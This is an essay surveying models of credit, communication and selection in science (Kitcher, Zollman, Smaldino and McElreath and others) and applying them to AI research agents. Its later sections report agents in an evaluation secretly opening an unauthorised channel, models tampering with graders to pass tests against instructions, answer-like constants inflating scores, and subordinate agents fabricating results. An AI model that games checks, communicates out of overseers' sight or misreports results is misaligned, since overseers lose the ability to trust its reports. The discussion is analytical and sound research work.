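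Kitcher shows that for curves of this shape, credit-seekers split roughly in proportion to the two methods' maximum chances of success, which here would put 6.4 people on A. But he also considers methods that need a critical mass, where self-interest can fail. Suppose a hundred researchers are all on A, and a method needs thirty people to reach its full potential. By Kitcher's formula, someone who moved to B alone would have about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.7% if she stayed, so nobody moves. If ten people moved together, each would have about a 1% chance. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy can help, because a laboratory director who changes her mind takes her graduate students with her.

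### Why only the first finisher gets credit

The priority rule gives almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This looks harsh, since a scientist who finishes a week after her rival may have worked just as hard. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule by how it benefits society. Once somebody has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again adds little, so rewarding only the first success directs effort to where it is most useful.

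*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes how Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which pays each researcher for how much she raises her own project's chance of success. In the worked example, Marge leads to a 5/5 split. That puts one person too many on B, because a success on B is useless if A succeeds too, as it usually does. Under the priority rule, researchers collect the same payments only if their method finishes first, and each method is equally likely to finish first when both succeed. This makes B less attractive, so one person moves to A, and the resulting 6/4 split is the best possible.

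The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), were more interested in disclosure. An employer can't easily see how hard a scientist is thinking, so it makes sense to reward results, but a secret result is no use to other scientists. The priority rule deals with both problems because it rewards results and, as Merton had noted, only published ones. The rule also makes research a risky way to earn a living, and a teaching salary protects scientists who are beaten to a result.

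In *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher of biology David Hull compared science to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Scientists want others to use their work because use brings credit, and they need other people's results for their own research. This gives them selfish reasons to cite their colleagues and to check any result they plan to rely on. Hull also used this to explain why scientists treat fabrication as worse than stealing credit, since false data can harm everyone who builds on them and not just one colleague.

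These arguments assume that credit reaches the right person. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that it often doesn't, because each scientist credits whoever they associate with an idea. Biologists credit Ernst Mayr with the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, although J. Baker drew it about thirty years earlier. Thomas Schelling's famous model of segregation is a special case of one James Sakoda published earlier. In Rubin and Schneider's model, well-connected scientists collect credit at the expense of others who are just as able, which can make the division of labour worse than it could be.

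### What credit-seekers need to know

The researchers in the worked example know how many people are on each method and how its chance of success grows with numbers. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated what happens without this knowledge. They scattered 500 scientists over a surface and let each see only the choices of those within a certain distance, which represented how far news travels. The scientists chose between two equally rewarding projects, an easier one and a harder one that needed more people. Under Marge, scientists who could see everybody divided themselves well. When they could see only half as far as that required, most chose the easier project, and below about 30%, nobody worked on the harder one. Someone who sees few colleagues on a project underestimates how crowded it is, and so overestimates the difference she would make.

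Disagreement about the projects' difficulty did less damage. It put between 1% and 12% of the 500 on the wrong project, depending on how much they disagreed and how much the projects differed.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a project has a true chance of success between zero and one. Chemists working with phlogiston were never going to discover how combustion works, whatever their odds looked like at the time, so a figure such as 0.7 can only be somebody's estimate. Kitcher anticipated part of this objection and replied that the exact numbers idealise the ordinary sense that too many people are using a method. That seems reasonable for a small field in which everyone knows everyone. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that the search for the structure of DNA was such a field, but they doubt that many others are.

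### Credit and haste

Credit also affects how carefully people work. Scientists worry about being "scooped" by a rival who publishes first. *How evolution can change science for the better* (ASU News, 2021) describes a model by Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan in which this competition tempts scientists to cut corners.

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, shows that a scientist can have a reason to rush even without a rival. She works on a study until she thinks the result has probability *p* of holding up, and then submits it. The more certain she wants to be, the fewer studies she finishes, so her speed *λ*(*p*) falls as *p* rises. Reviewers accept an accurate result with probability *β* and an erroneous one with probability *α*, and the two kinds of publication earn her credit *c*ₐ and *c*ₑ on average. Her expected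 credit per unit of time is

*λ*(*p*) × [*βc*ₐ*p* + *αc*ₑ(1 − *p*)].

Suppose that *λ*(*p*) = 1 − *p*², which Heesen uses as an illustration, and that reviewers accept 80% of accurate results and 40% of erroneous ones. If a published error earns half as much credit as an accurate result, a scientist maximizes her credit by submitting when she is only 48% sure of her result. If a published error does half as much harm to society as an accurate result does good, society benefits most if she waits until she is 65% sure. Waiting for certainty would be worse, because she would never publish anything.

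These acceptance rates and values are invented, but the gap between 48% and 65% has a general cause. Reviewers let some errors through, and those errors harm the author less than they harm everyone else. The gap would close if reviewers never accepted an error, but it would not close through reforms aimed at journals' preference for positive results or at statistical tricks, because Heesen's model includes neither.

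Kitcher assumes that all his chemists can recognise a correct answer when someone produces it. In many fields, somebody has to repeat the work to check the answer, and the priority rule gives little or no credit for that. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that Kitcher and Strevens's favourable view of the rule therefore depends on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate.

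### Fraud for credit and fraud for truth

Many sociologists blame fraud on the desire for credit, and some reformers want scientists to care more about accuracy. *On Fraud* (Bright 2016) argues that this change might not reduce fraud. In Bright's model, several scholars investigate the same question, and each gets private evidence for one answer. Each then publishes an answer, and the community adopts the most popular one. A scholar commits fraud if she publishes an answer her evidence didn't support.

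In one hypothetical case, three scholars study the same yes-or-no question. The first two have published opposite answers, so the third will decide what the community believes. Her experiment came out yes, but she distrusts it and is fairly sure that the truth is no. If she cares only about the community believing the truth, she should falsely report a no. A scholar who cares only about credit has less reason to lie, because the community will adopt whatever answer she gives and credit her for it, so even a small risk of punishment would keep her honest.

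The credit-seeker is tempted to misreport in a different situation, when the other two have both published "no". She can't change the outcome, so she may report her own "yes" as a "no" to be on the winning side.

Bright proves that a small penalty for fraud makes credit-seekers honest more often than truth-seekers when a scholar's publication would be decisive and she could persuade the community of the answer she believes. The result changes if scholars trust their own experiments almost completely, since someone who believes her result can promote the truth by reporting it. Bright defines fraud more broadly than usual, but the motive is realistic. A researcher who is sure of a theory may sincerely think that a contrary measurement is a fluke and that publishing it would mislead people.

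Career incentives can also encourage questionable research practices. Heesen (2021), in *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science*, models how high-status academics gain further status more easily than others, and finds that these practices can benefit a researcher over a career even if they don't for any one publication. Competition for jobs can favour them even when they bring no benefit on average. Suppose an honest researcher reliably publishes five papers before applying for a job, while one who uses questionable practices has an even chance of publishing seven or, if colleagues catch her, two. The practices lower the average to four and a half papers, but if the job requires six, only researchers who use them can get it.

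### Agents without careers

An AI agent without a career doesn't have this reason to cheat, but it also doesn't have the reason Kitcher's egoists had to choose different methods. Ten copies of one model, each told to use the method most likely to work, may all choose A. Research ideas from language models already show similar overlap. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 such ideas were not duplicates.

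Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests a journal in which the people or organisations running the agents earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers. The incentive then applies to someone with a lasting identity. Törnberg acknowledges that this may also produce many superficial reviews, and says that researchers poorly understand how agents respond to incentives.

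Agents might acquire an equivalent of credit-seeking from their training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score, so the scoring rule can influence agents' choices as the priority rule influences scientists' choices. If each agent in the worked example gets full marks whenever its own method succeeds, training will favour A for all of them. If instead the agents on a successful method divide the marks, they have the same incentives as the credit-seekers who settled at 7/3. Training could also encourage haste, because an agent scored on how many results it gets past an imperfect grader in a given time faces the same trade-off as Heesen's scientist, whether or not it wants fame.

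Developers could instead score all ten agents on whether any of them succeeds, which would favour the 6/4 split. This resembles what Kitcher calls an altruistic ideal of rationality, and it is probably easier to aim for in software than in people. But Bright's model suggests that an agent that cares mainly about what the collective ends up believing has a reason to misreport a result it distrusts, so developers would also have to train it to report its data faithfully.

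### Assigning the work directly

A company that ran an AI research collective could act as Kitcher's philosopher-monarch and assign six agents to A and four to B, without relying on credit. Human science already relies partly on deliberate organisation. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions, as well as an invisible hand, determine how scientists divide their work. The company could also keep a complete record of what each agent was working on, so its agents would not have the limited view of each other's work that misled Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists.

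A planner would still have to estimate the success curves. Asaria and colleagues object that a planner must know in advance which questions will be productive, and they let groups of agents compete for computing time instead. They have not yet compared the two arrangements with equal computing power.

In the worked example, ignorance about the methods barely lowers the chance of success. A planner who knew nothing about the curves and split the researchers evenly would have a 0.80 chance of success. Ten agents who each tossed a coin to choose a method would average 0.79. Even if B turned out to be worthless, the six people on A would have a 0.69 chance, barely less than all ten would. The loss is small because there are only two methods and each needs only a few people. If there were fifty methods and each needed thirty people before it was likely to work, a planner with a few hundred agents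 would have to leave out most of the methods, and might well leave out the right one.

Researchers competing for credit also have to estimate the curves, so the difficulty remains. But many people make the estimates separately, and someone who is unusually optimistic about a neglected method can try it without persuading a planner. Copies of one model would probably overlook the same methods whether they competed for credit or took orders.

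## Models of diversity, communication and criticism

Kitcher's model explains how a community could come to try several methods at once. Whether the community then finds out which method is best depends on what its members tell one another and whether they catch each other's mistakes. Philosophers and economists have built models in which a group doesn't always do better when it shares more evidence or has abler members, contrary to what most people would expect. Critics have shown that these results depend on quite special conditions.

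### Criticism between people with different assumptions

The idea that knowledge depends on criticism goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), the philosopher Helen Longino explains why even very careful scientists need criticism. She thinks that observation and experiment are the best grounds for judging a theory, but that theories always go beyond the data. For example, the data may show only that two things occur together, while the theory says that one causes the other. Scientists fill this gap with background assumptions, so the same data can support different theories.

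In the first half of the twentieth century, for example, doctors sometimes found bacteria in ulcerated stomachs. Most assumed that a healthy stomach is sterile and concluded that the bacteria had arrived by accident or after the ulcer formed (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*). Without that assumption, finding bacteria would have been a reason to suspect that they caused the ulcer, which they usually do.

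A scientist can easily overlook an assumption that she has never had to defend. Longino's remedy is criticism from people who don't share it. On her account, as Lee and Schunn explain, objectivity is a matter of degree and belongs to communities and their procedures rather than to individuals. She sets four conditions for a community:

- It has recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions, such as journals and conferences.
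- It takes up criticism. Tolerating dissent is not enough, and the community's beliefs have to change over time in response.
- It has public standards for judging theories, so that critics can show why their objections matter. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that consensus comes from argument and not from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters.

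Longino calls her fourth condition "tempered equality" in her 2002 book *The Fate of Knowledge*, as Rolin (2021) notes, because she doesn't think everybody's opinion counts equally on every subject. Lee and Schunn explain that education and intellectual capacity temper the equality. A physicist who spots an arithmetic mistake in a drug trial deserves an answer, but pharmacologists can give less weight to her views on the choice of drug.

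Longino claims that in a community like this "no set of assumptions dominates simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility". This seems too strong if all the members hold the same assumption, because they could have excellent journals and open minds and still never think to question it. The community also needs members who differ, and Longino agrees, since Rolin quotes her as saying that effective criticism requires a diversity of perspectives. But we can't tell from her argument how different the members have to be, or how much they should talk to one another.

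### Zollman's model of communication

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, studies the effects of communication using a model devised by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, a group of medical researchers knows how often the current treatment works, but not whether a new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse.

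1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
2. She uses whichever treatment she thinks better. Only researchers who use the new treatment produce evidence about it.
3. She looks at her own results and those of her neighbours in the network, and updates her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
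4. The group repeats steps 2 and 3 until everyone uses the old treatment, so that no more evidence can arrive, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Zollman set up the model so that the new treatment was better, and ran it 10,000 times for each of several networks. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of only two neighbours. In a wheel, one member of the ring is also connected to everybody else. In a complete network, everybody sees everyone's results. The ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment and the complete network the least likely, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed.

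A complete network is less reliable because unlucky results reach everyone at once. If the first few trials of the new treatment happen to go badly, all the researchers may give it up, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds. In a ring, the bad results reach only a few researchers, and others keep testing. This failure can happen only when the new treatment is better, because when the old one is better, every network eventually returns to it.

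Researchers in Zollman's model always use the treatment they believe in. Their disagreement is enough to keep them from all working on the same thing, whereas Kitcher's egoists need the prospect of a prize.

### A worked example

Suppose the old treatment succeeds half the time and the new one, unknown to the researchers, succeeds 60% of the time. Each of three researchers describes her belief about the new treatment's success rate with a beta distribution, as in a version of the model that Zollman published in 2010. A Beta(*α*, *β*) belief implies an expected success rate of *α*/(*α* + *β*). A researcher updates her belief by adding the number of successes she has seen to *α* and the number of failures to *β*.

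All three researchers start with a Beta(2, 1) prior, so they expect the new treatment to work two-thirds of the time. Each tries it on ten patients. The table compares full sharing with a line network, in which the first and third researchers see only their own results and the second researcher's.

| Researcher | Own successes | Estimate with full sharing | Successes she sees in a line | Estimate in a line |
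|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 16/33 (0.48) | 7 of 20 | 9/23 (0.39) |
| Second | 4 of 10 | 16/33 (0.48) | 14 of 30 | 16/33 (0.48) |
| Third | 7 of 10 | 16/33 (0.48) | 11 of 20 | 13/23 (0.57) |

With full sharing, everyone has seen 14 successes and 16 failures. Their estimates fall just below one half, so they all stop testing the better treatment for good. In the line, the third researcher keeps testing it, only because she hasn't heard about the worst results. If she has six successes in ten more patients, the second researcher's estimate rises to 22/43, slightly above one half, and the second researcher starts using the better treatment again. The first researcher will then see the second's results and may eventually follow.

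This start was unlucky but not very rare. Before anyone treats a patient, the chance that all three will give up after the first round is about 10% with full sharing and about 4% in a line.

### When less communication helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran Zollman's model under a wider range of conditions for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). In his simulations, the new treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. In theirs, with ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

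The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring settled on the better treatment in every run, and the complete network did so in 99.12% of runs. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Fewer trials per round made the advantage larger. The worked example shows the effect, even though the new treatment is a lot better, because it has only three researchers with ten patients each. If each treated 100 patients, the chance that full sharing would make them all give up on the new treatment after the first round would fall from about 10% to less than 0.1%. Rosenstock and her colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when the question is hard to settle, the group is small and there is little data, and that in easier cases it slows everybody down.

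Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that withholding data is the right remedy when the conditions do hold, because that is when researchers most need data. A group can instead require a minimum amount of evidence before it drops an option, or some members can keep testing the option that looks worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the treatment they think is inferior. The ring does better than the complete network when they do this 5% of the time, but worse when they do it 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues mention another model in which connected networks do better because some members are biased and try to persuade the others.

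Sparse networks, stubbornness and exploration all keep several options under consideration for a while, which Zollman calls transient diversity. He found that stubborn researchers, who start with strong beliefs, do best when they share everything. If they are also poorly connected, they may never agree, so the diversity has to be temporary. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to many other ways of improving teamwork, including noisy communication and people's reluctance to change what they are doing.

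Evidence from real groups is limited. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two experiments that give some support to the effect. In one, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to search a space for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult.

### The ulcer case

Zollman's main historical example was the bacterial theory of ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His staining method could not reveal the bacterium responsible, *Helicobacter pylori*, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified in the 1980s. On the usual account, Palmer's study was so widely read that researchers everywhere abandoned the bacterial theory, much as the simulated scientists in Zollman's complete network abandon a good treatment.

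Radomski and colleagues checked whether researchers had been pursuing the bacterial theory before Palmer by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among other factors. By comparison, 145 papers contained the string "acid". Palmer could hardly have led researchers away from a theory that so few were working on. The search doesn't show why researchers had lost interest, and it leaves out papers in other languages, but Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of harm from too much communication.

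They also point out that when a mistake is widely read, more people might notice it. Zollman's model leaves this out, because its researchers accept every result they see and never ask whether a neighbour used the wrong stain. Freedberg and Barron had warned about the staining method before 1954, and Palmer cited their paper. The case fits Longino's account better than Zollman's, because the warning was public but the field did not act on it, and most researchers shared the assumption that bacteria had no role in ulcers.

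### Whether diversity beats ability

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100, arranged in a ring. Each simulated problem solver has three jump lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a jump would land on a higher number, and stops when none would. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no member can find a higher number.

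In one version, with jumps of up to 12 points, a team of the ten best individual solvers reached about 92.6 on average, while a team of ten solvers picked at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps and got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, if the pool of candidates is large enough, there is a team size at which a random team beats a team of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best one, and that one type of solver is better than all the others. Crucially, it also assumes that wherever a team is stuck, some type of solver could improve on its answer.

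A small example shows most of the proof. Suppose solver X gets stuck only at a dead end P, and solver Y gets stuck at two others, Q and R. X is better on her own, so in a large enough pool, the ten best candidates are all copies of X. Those ten will still get stuck at P, but X and Y together never get stuck, because each can move on from the other's dead ends.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that it is trivial without the mathematics, since it compares a team that is assumed to solve everything with clones of a single solver who can't. She also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists already use randomness to improve their algorithms.

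Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that a random draw helps because it produces teams with different ways of searching. This seems right about the simulation, because if a manager deliberately picked solvers with different jumps, they would still get past one another's dead ends. But his reply doesn't answer the objection that the theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from its main assumption.

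"Ability" in the simulation is also odd, because the numbers on the ring are random and a solver who does well on one ring has no skill that would help her on the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar values and skill carried over between problems. They found that teams of the best solvers could then outperform random teams. A group of surgeons would probably plan an operation better than a random group of people, however varied the random group's ideas.

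### Copies of one model

Thompson's complaint about clones is much weaker when the solvers are AI agents. A company that runs its best model ten times gets something close to the theorem's team of clones, whereas the ten best engineers would still be ten different people. Different prompts, tools and random choices would make the copies search somewhat differently, but experiments are needed to show whether this gets them past the points where the model usually gets stuck. Adding a second model helps only if it can do something the first can't, so a much weaker model might add little to a strong one.

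In Zollman's model, disagreement comes mainly from researchers' different starting beliefs. Copies of one AI model would start with similar beliefs, and if they shared every result at once, they would continue to agree. Together they would act like a single researcher with a lot of data. Errors due to bad luck would not be a serious problem, because a large collective could run enough trials to make a misleading average very unlikely, as simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues suggest.

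Arranging the copies in a ring would not help with an error of method that they all share. Suppose that every copy uses the same faulty test, which misses a quarter of the new treatment's successes. A success rate of 60% then looks like 45% to every copy, and they give up the better treatment.

Törnberg proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, so that their mistakes are less alike. The reviewers would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, and a record of which model did what would help people detect shared errors. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so these measures would reduce the problem but not remove it.

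Developers can protect against premature agreement without hiding any data, for example by telling one agent in twenty to keep testing whichever option looks worse. A ring's slowness would matter little if each round were a quick calculation, but much more if each were a laboratory experiment.

Few experiments bear directly on these models. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024), Li and colleagues had language-model agents debate their answers to set problems. Agents that saw only some of the others' answers did at least as well as agents that saw them all, and used less computing power. This resembles Zollman's result, but the agents exchanged arguments about problems with known answers and received no new evidence from outside.

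Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested the rules around the agents. In one experiment, the inhabitants of a simulated mining settlement followed fixed rules, and a tribunal judged why parts of the mine had collapsed. Without a record of what a warning sign had shown earlier, the tribunal blamed the wrong cause in 44 of 107 sabotage cases; with the record, it did so in 4. In another experiment, they ran all five inhabitants on one language model, and the settlement's software accepted no false claims that work was finished. They did not compare mixed groups with uniform ones or vary who could talk to whom.

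Agents may also communicate when their developers intend them to work separately. Törnberg describes an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Before treating such agents' answers as independent, researchers would have to check that the agents had not communicated.

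## Selection for scores and the spread of bad methods

Heesen's scientist rushes because she can see that rushing benefits her. But bad methods can also spread among scientists who never think about such benefits, if laboratories with worse methods publish more papers and therefore train more of the next generation.

### How a measure loses its value

A university can't easily judge the research of a hundred job applicants, so it may count their papers. At first the count is informative, because someone with more papers has usually done more work. Once jobs depend on the count, researchers benefit from anything that raises it, such as splitting one study into three papers, and it becomes less informative. The social scientist Donald Campbell stated the general rule in 1976: the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor.

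In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe researchers who manipulated their *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The researchers invented an author, wrote six fake papers under that name that heavily cited the researchers' own work, and put them on a university server. When Google Scholar indexed the fakes, the researchers' *h*-indices rose dramatically. Competition over the number of publications has also intensified. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

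### A simulation in which nobody cheats

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories, all of them honest. In each round, a laboratory may test a new hypothesis, and one in ten of these hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones, and each paper earns its laboratory a point. After each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most points. The copy inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes, much as a student who starts her own laboratory keeps most of the habits she learned.

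A laboratory's power, *W*, is the probability that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its effort, *e*, runs from 1 to 100 and covers whatever helps it avoid false positives without missing true effects, such as better controls. The probability that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is false is

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

With *W* = 0.8 and *e* = 75, the denominator is 16 and *α* is 0.05. With *e* = 1, the denominator is 1.2 and *α* is 0.67. Effort also takes time, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. The table shows what these formulas imply over 100 rounds for three laboratories with a power of 0.8.

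| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies | Positive findings | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 76.5 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 | 68 | 8 | 60 | 12% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. Faster work explains a small part of the difference, but most of it comes from mistaking false hypotheses for true ones. The least careful laboratory also makes more true discoveries than the most careful one, but only eight of its 68 papers report true findings, and readers can't tell which.

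When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort change, effort fell steadily and false findings came to dominate the literature. When they held effort fixed and let power change, the laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true. They consider the second outcome unrealistic, because institutions can measure at least some aspects of power, whereas reviewers find false positives very hard to spot.

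Bad methods spread in the simulation without anyone responding to the incentives. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked giraffes had more offspring, not because any giraffe stretched. A psychologist may sincerely believe that twenty volunteers are enough for a study. If small studies help her publish more, she will train more students, and they will believe it too. Sanctions, which Merton used to explain scientists' good conduct, offer little protection here because they deter only people who know they are breaking a rule.

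### Adding replication to the simulation

Replication did not prevent effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even though they made the conditions very favourable to it. Journals published every replication, each worth half a point, and a laboratory lost 100 points if its own finding failed to replicate. When they fixed the share of replications at half of all studies, effort fell more slowly but still eventually reached its minimum.

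A simpler simulation helped explain why such a harsh penalty failed. With enough replication, careful laboratories scored higher on average than careless ones, but the few careless laboratories that were not caught had the highest scores. If the next generation learns mainly from the top performers, careless methods can spread even when they score lower on average.

One of the simulation's published results was wrong. For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description, and the programmer avoided looking at the original code. When laboratories' replication rates could evolve, the new program gave a different curve. The original code had used the starting replication rate for every laboratory, so a laboratory's own rate had no effect on its success. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction.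 The error had lasted more than six years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it.

In the corrected run, replications rose to nearly 100% of studies and then collapsed, and the false-positive rate still reached 0.67. Most of this follows from how points were awarded. A replication earned a certain half point, while a careful laboratory's new study had only a 12.5% chance of earning one point, so laboratories switched to replication. They did the replications quickly because journals published them no matter how careless they were. Once the laboratories' methods were so poor that most new hypotheses seemed true, new studies again earned more on average. The simulation rewarded laboratories for doing replications rather than for findings that hold up.

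### Evidence from real laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. For small effects, power averaged 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power did not improve over the period, although statisticians had been complaining about the problem since 1962.

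This fits the theory only loosely, because the simulation predicts that methods get worse, while the data show that one aspect of them stayed bad. Researchers might also run small studies because large ones are expensive. A separate model by Higginson and Munafò, described in *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, comes closer to the observed figure. In that model, research groups benefit most from seeking novel results with small studies that have only 10% to 40% power.

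The same rewards also support people who do cheat. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or worthless papers, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson et al., 2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with about 15 years for all papers. Better detection may account for some of that growth, and some of the suspected papers may be legitimate. The study also found that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30% of those it later retracted. Merton relied on qualified peers to check research, and this pattern suggests that some of those peers may have been involved in the fraud.

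### Lotteries and open science

Universities change their hiring slowly, so *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) tested reforms that funders and journals could adopt sooner. It added grants to the simulation and made laboratories stop work when their money ran out. The simulation left out the extra time that careful work takes, so it probably overstates how effective the reforms would be.

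Giving grants to the laboratories with the most papers made false findings spread. Awarding grants by lottery slowed this spread, but the eventual outcome was no better, because a lottery doesn't favour careful laboratories. Funding the most rigorous applicants worked well, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to requalify often.

The funder doesn't have to be very strict. Smaldino and colleagues also tried a lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates above 30%. In many cases, this cut the share of published findings that were false by 60% compared with an ordinary lottery. But a funder would need to know each laboratory's false-positive rate, and if that were easy to measure, universities could use it to choose whom to hire. Funding only the most rigorous laboratories also reduced the total number of papers.

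The other reforms were to publish negative results and to improve peer review. Without funding for rigour, each had to be almost perfect to help much. Together they removed many false findings from the literature but did much less to improve the laboratories, which kept producing false findings for reviewers to catch. Smaldino and colleagues warn that such a literature could deteriorate rapidly if anything disrupted this filtering.

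### Benchmarks in AI research

AI researchers have organised much of their field around benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared set of problems, such as photographs for a program to label, with a rule for scoring the answers. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the practice to the late 1980s, when AI had disappointed its funders and the US government pushed researchers towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Until then, researchers had judged one another's work mainly by peer review and theoretical argument, and rival camps often quarrelled.

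Koch and Peterson think benchmarks helped AI progress very quickly because everybody could see which methods worked. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Campbell's rule, since competing for a score can produce real improvements when the score is hard to raise in any other way. They also think benchmarks led nearly all researchers to build ever-larger deep learning models (method A, in Kitcher's terms) and neglect methods that might have been easier to explain or needed less electricity.

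A benchmark works less well when the system being tested can score points without solving the problems. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about a revised version of a widely used programming benchmark, reports that the score of one of the highest-ranked models fell by 21.48 percentage points after the revision blocked access to leaked answers.

### Training agents on scores

Smaldino and McElreath's argument requires only three conditions, which they take from Darwin: methods vary, the variation affects success, and successful methods get passed on. Reinforcement learning meets all three, because a model's attempts at a task vary, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the methods that scored well. If the grader sometimes accepts a bad result, training strengthens the methods that produced it, even without any intent to deceive. Developers select again when they keep the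 prompts and models that score best.

An agent may also understand what the grader checks and deliberately exploit it. Raising a score in ways that defeat the task's purpose is called reward hacking, whether or not the agent intends it. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which four models faced a sorting task that was sometimes impossible. The models often tampered with the evaluation to pass its tests, even when their instructions prohibited this, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

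Reward hacking can make a model's abilities very hard to measure. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. An intermediate way of counting gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust, but the 24-fold range suggests that the model cheated on a large share of the longer tasks.

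Research tasks with a single target seem to encourage the same behaviour. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, at improving a program's score on recordings of Quran recitation. All three Codex runs beat all three Claude runs by a wide margin, but Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 constants that looked like answers, while Claude's contained none. Some of the constants were legitimate, so the count overstates the memorising, and three runs each is a small sample. A developer who selected on the score alone would have chosen Codex without noticing these constants.

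Agents don't always behave like this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the full logs of two research projects carried out by agents and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with marketable claims and abandoned them in favour of negative results. Five times, a subordinate agent misrepresented or made up a result, and each time the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it. The agents may have behaved differently partly because these projects had no single number to maximise.

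### Searching for significant results

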